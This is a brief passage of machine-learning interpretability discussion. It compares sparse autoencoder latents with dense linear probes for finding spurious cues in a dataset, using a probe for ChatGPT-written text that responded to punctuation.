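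Dense probes can also expose spurious cues. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation, which points to the same flaw in the dataset. This weakens the claim that finding such flaws requires an SAE. But the researchers already knew about the cue from the SAE, so this check does not show that they would have noticed it otherwise. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone.

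Kantamneni and colleagues still see an advantage in separate latents, because a list of them can show several independent cues and how much each one matters, while a dense probe's strongest responses reveal its most prominent cue. An analyst who wants both accuracy and such a list can train a dense probe and use the SAE only to break down its score, as Tiwari and colleagues did. The analyst would first check how much of that score the SAE's reconstruction preserves.
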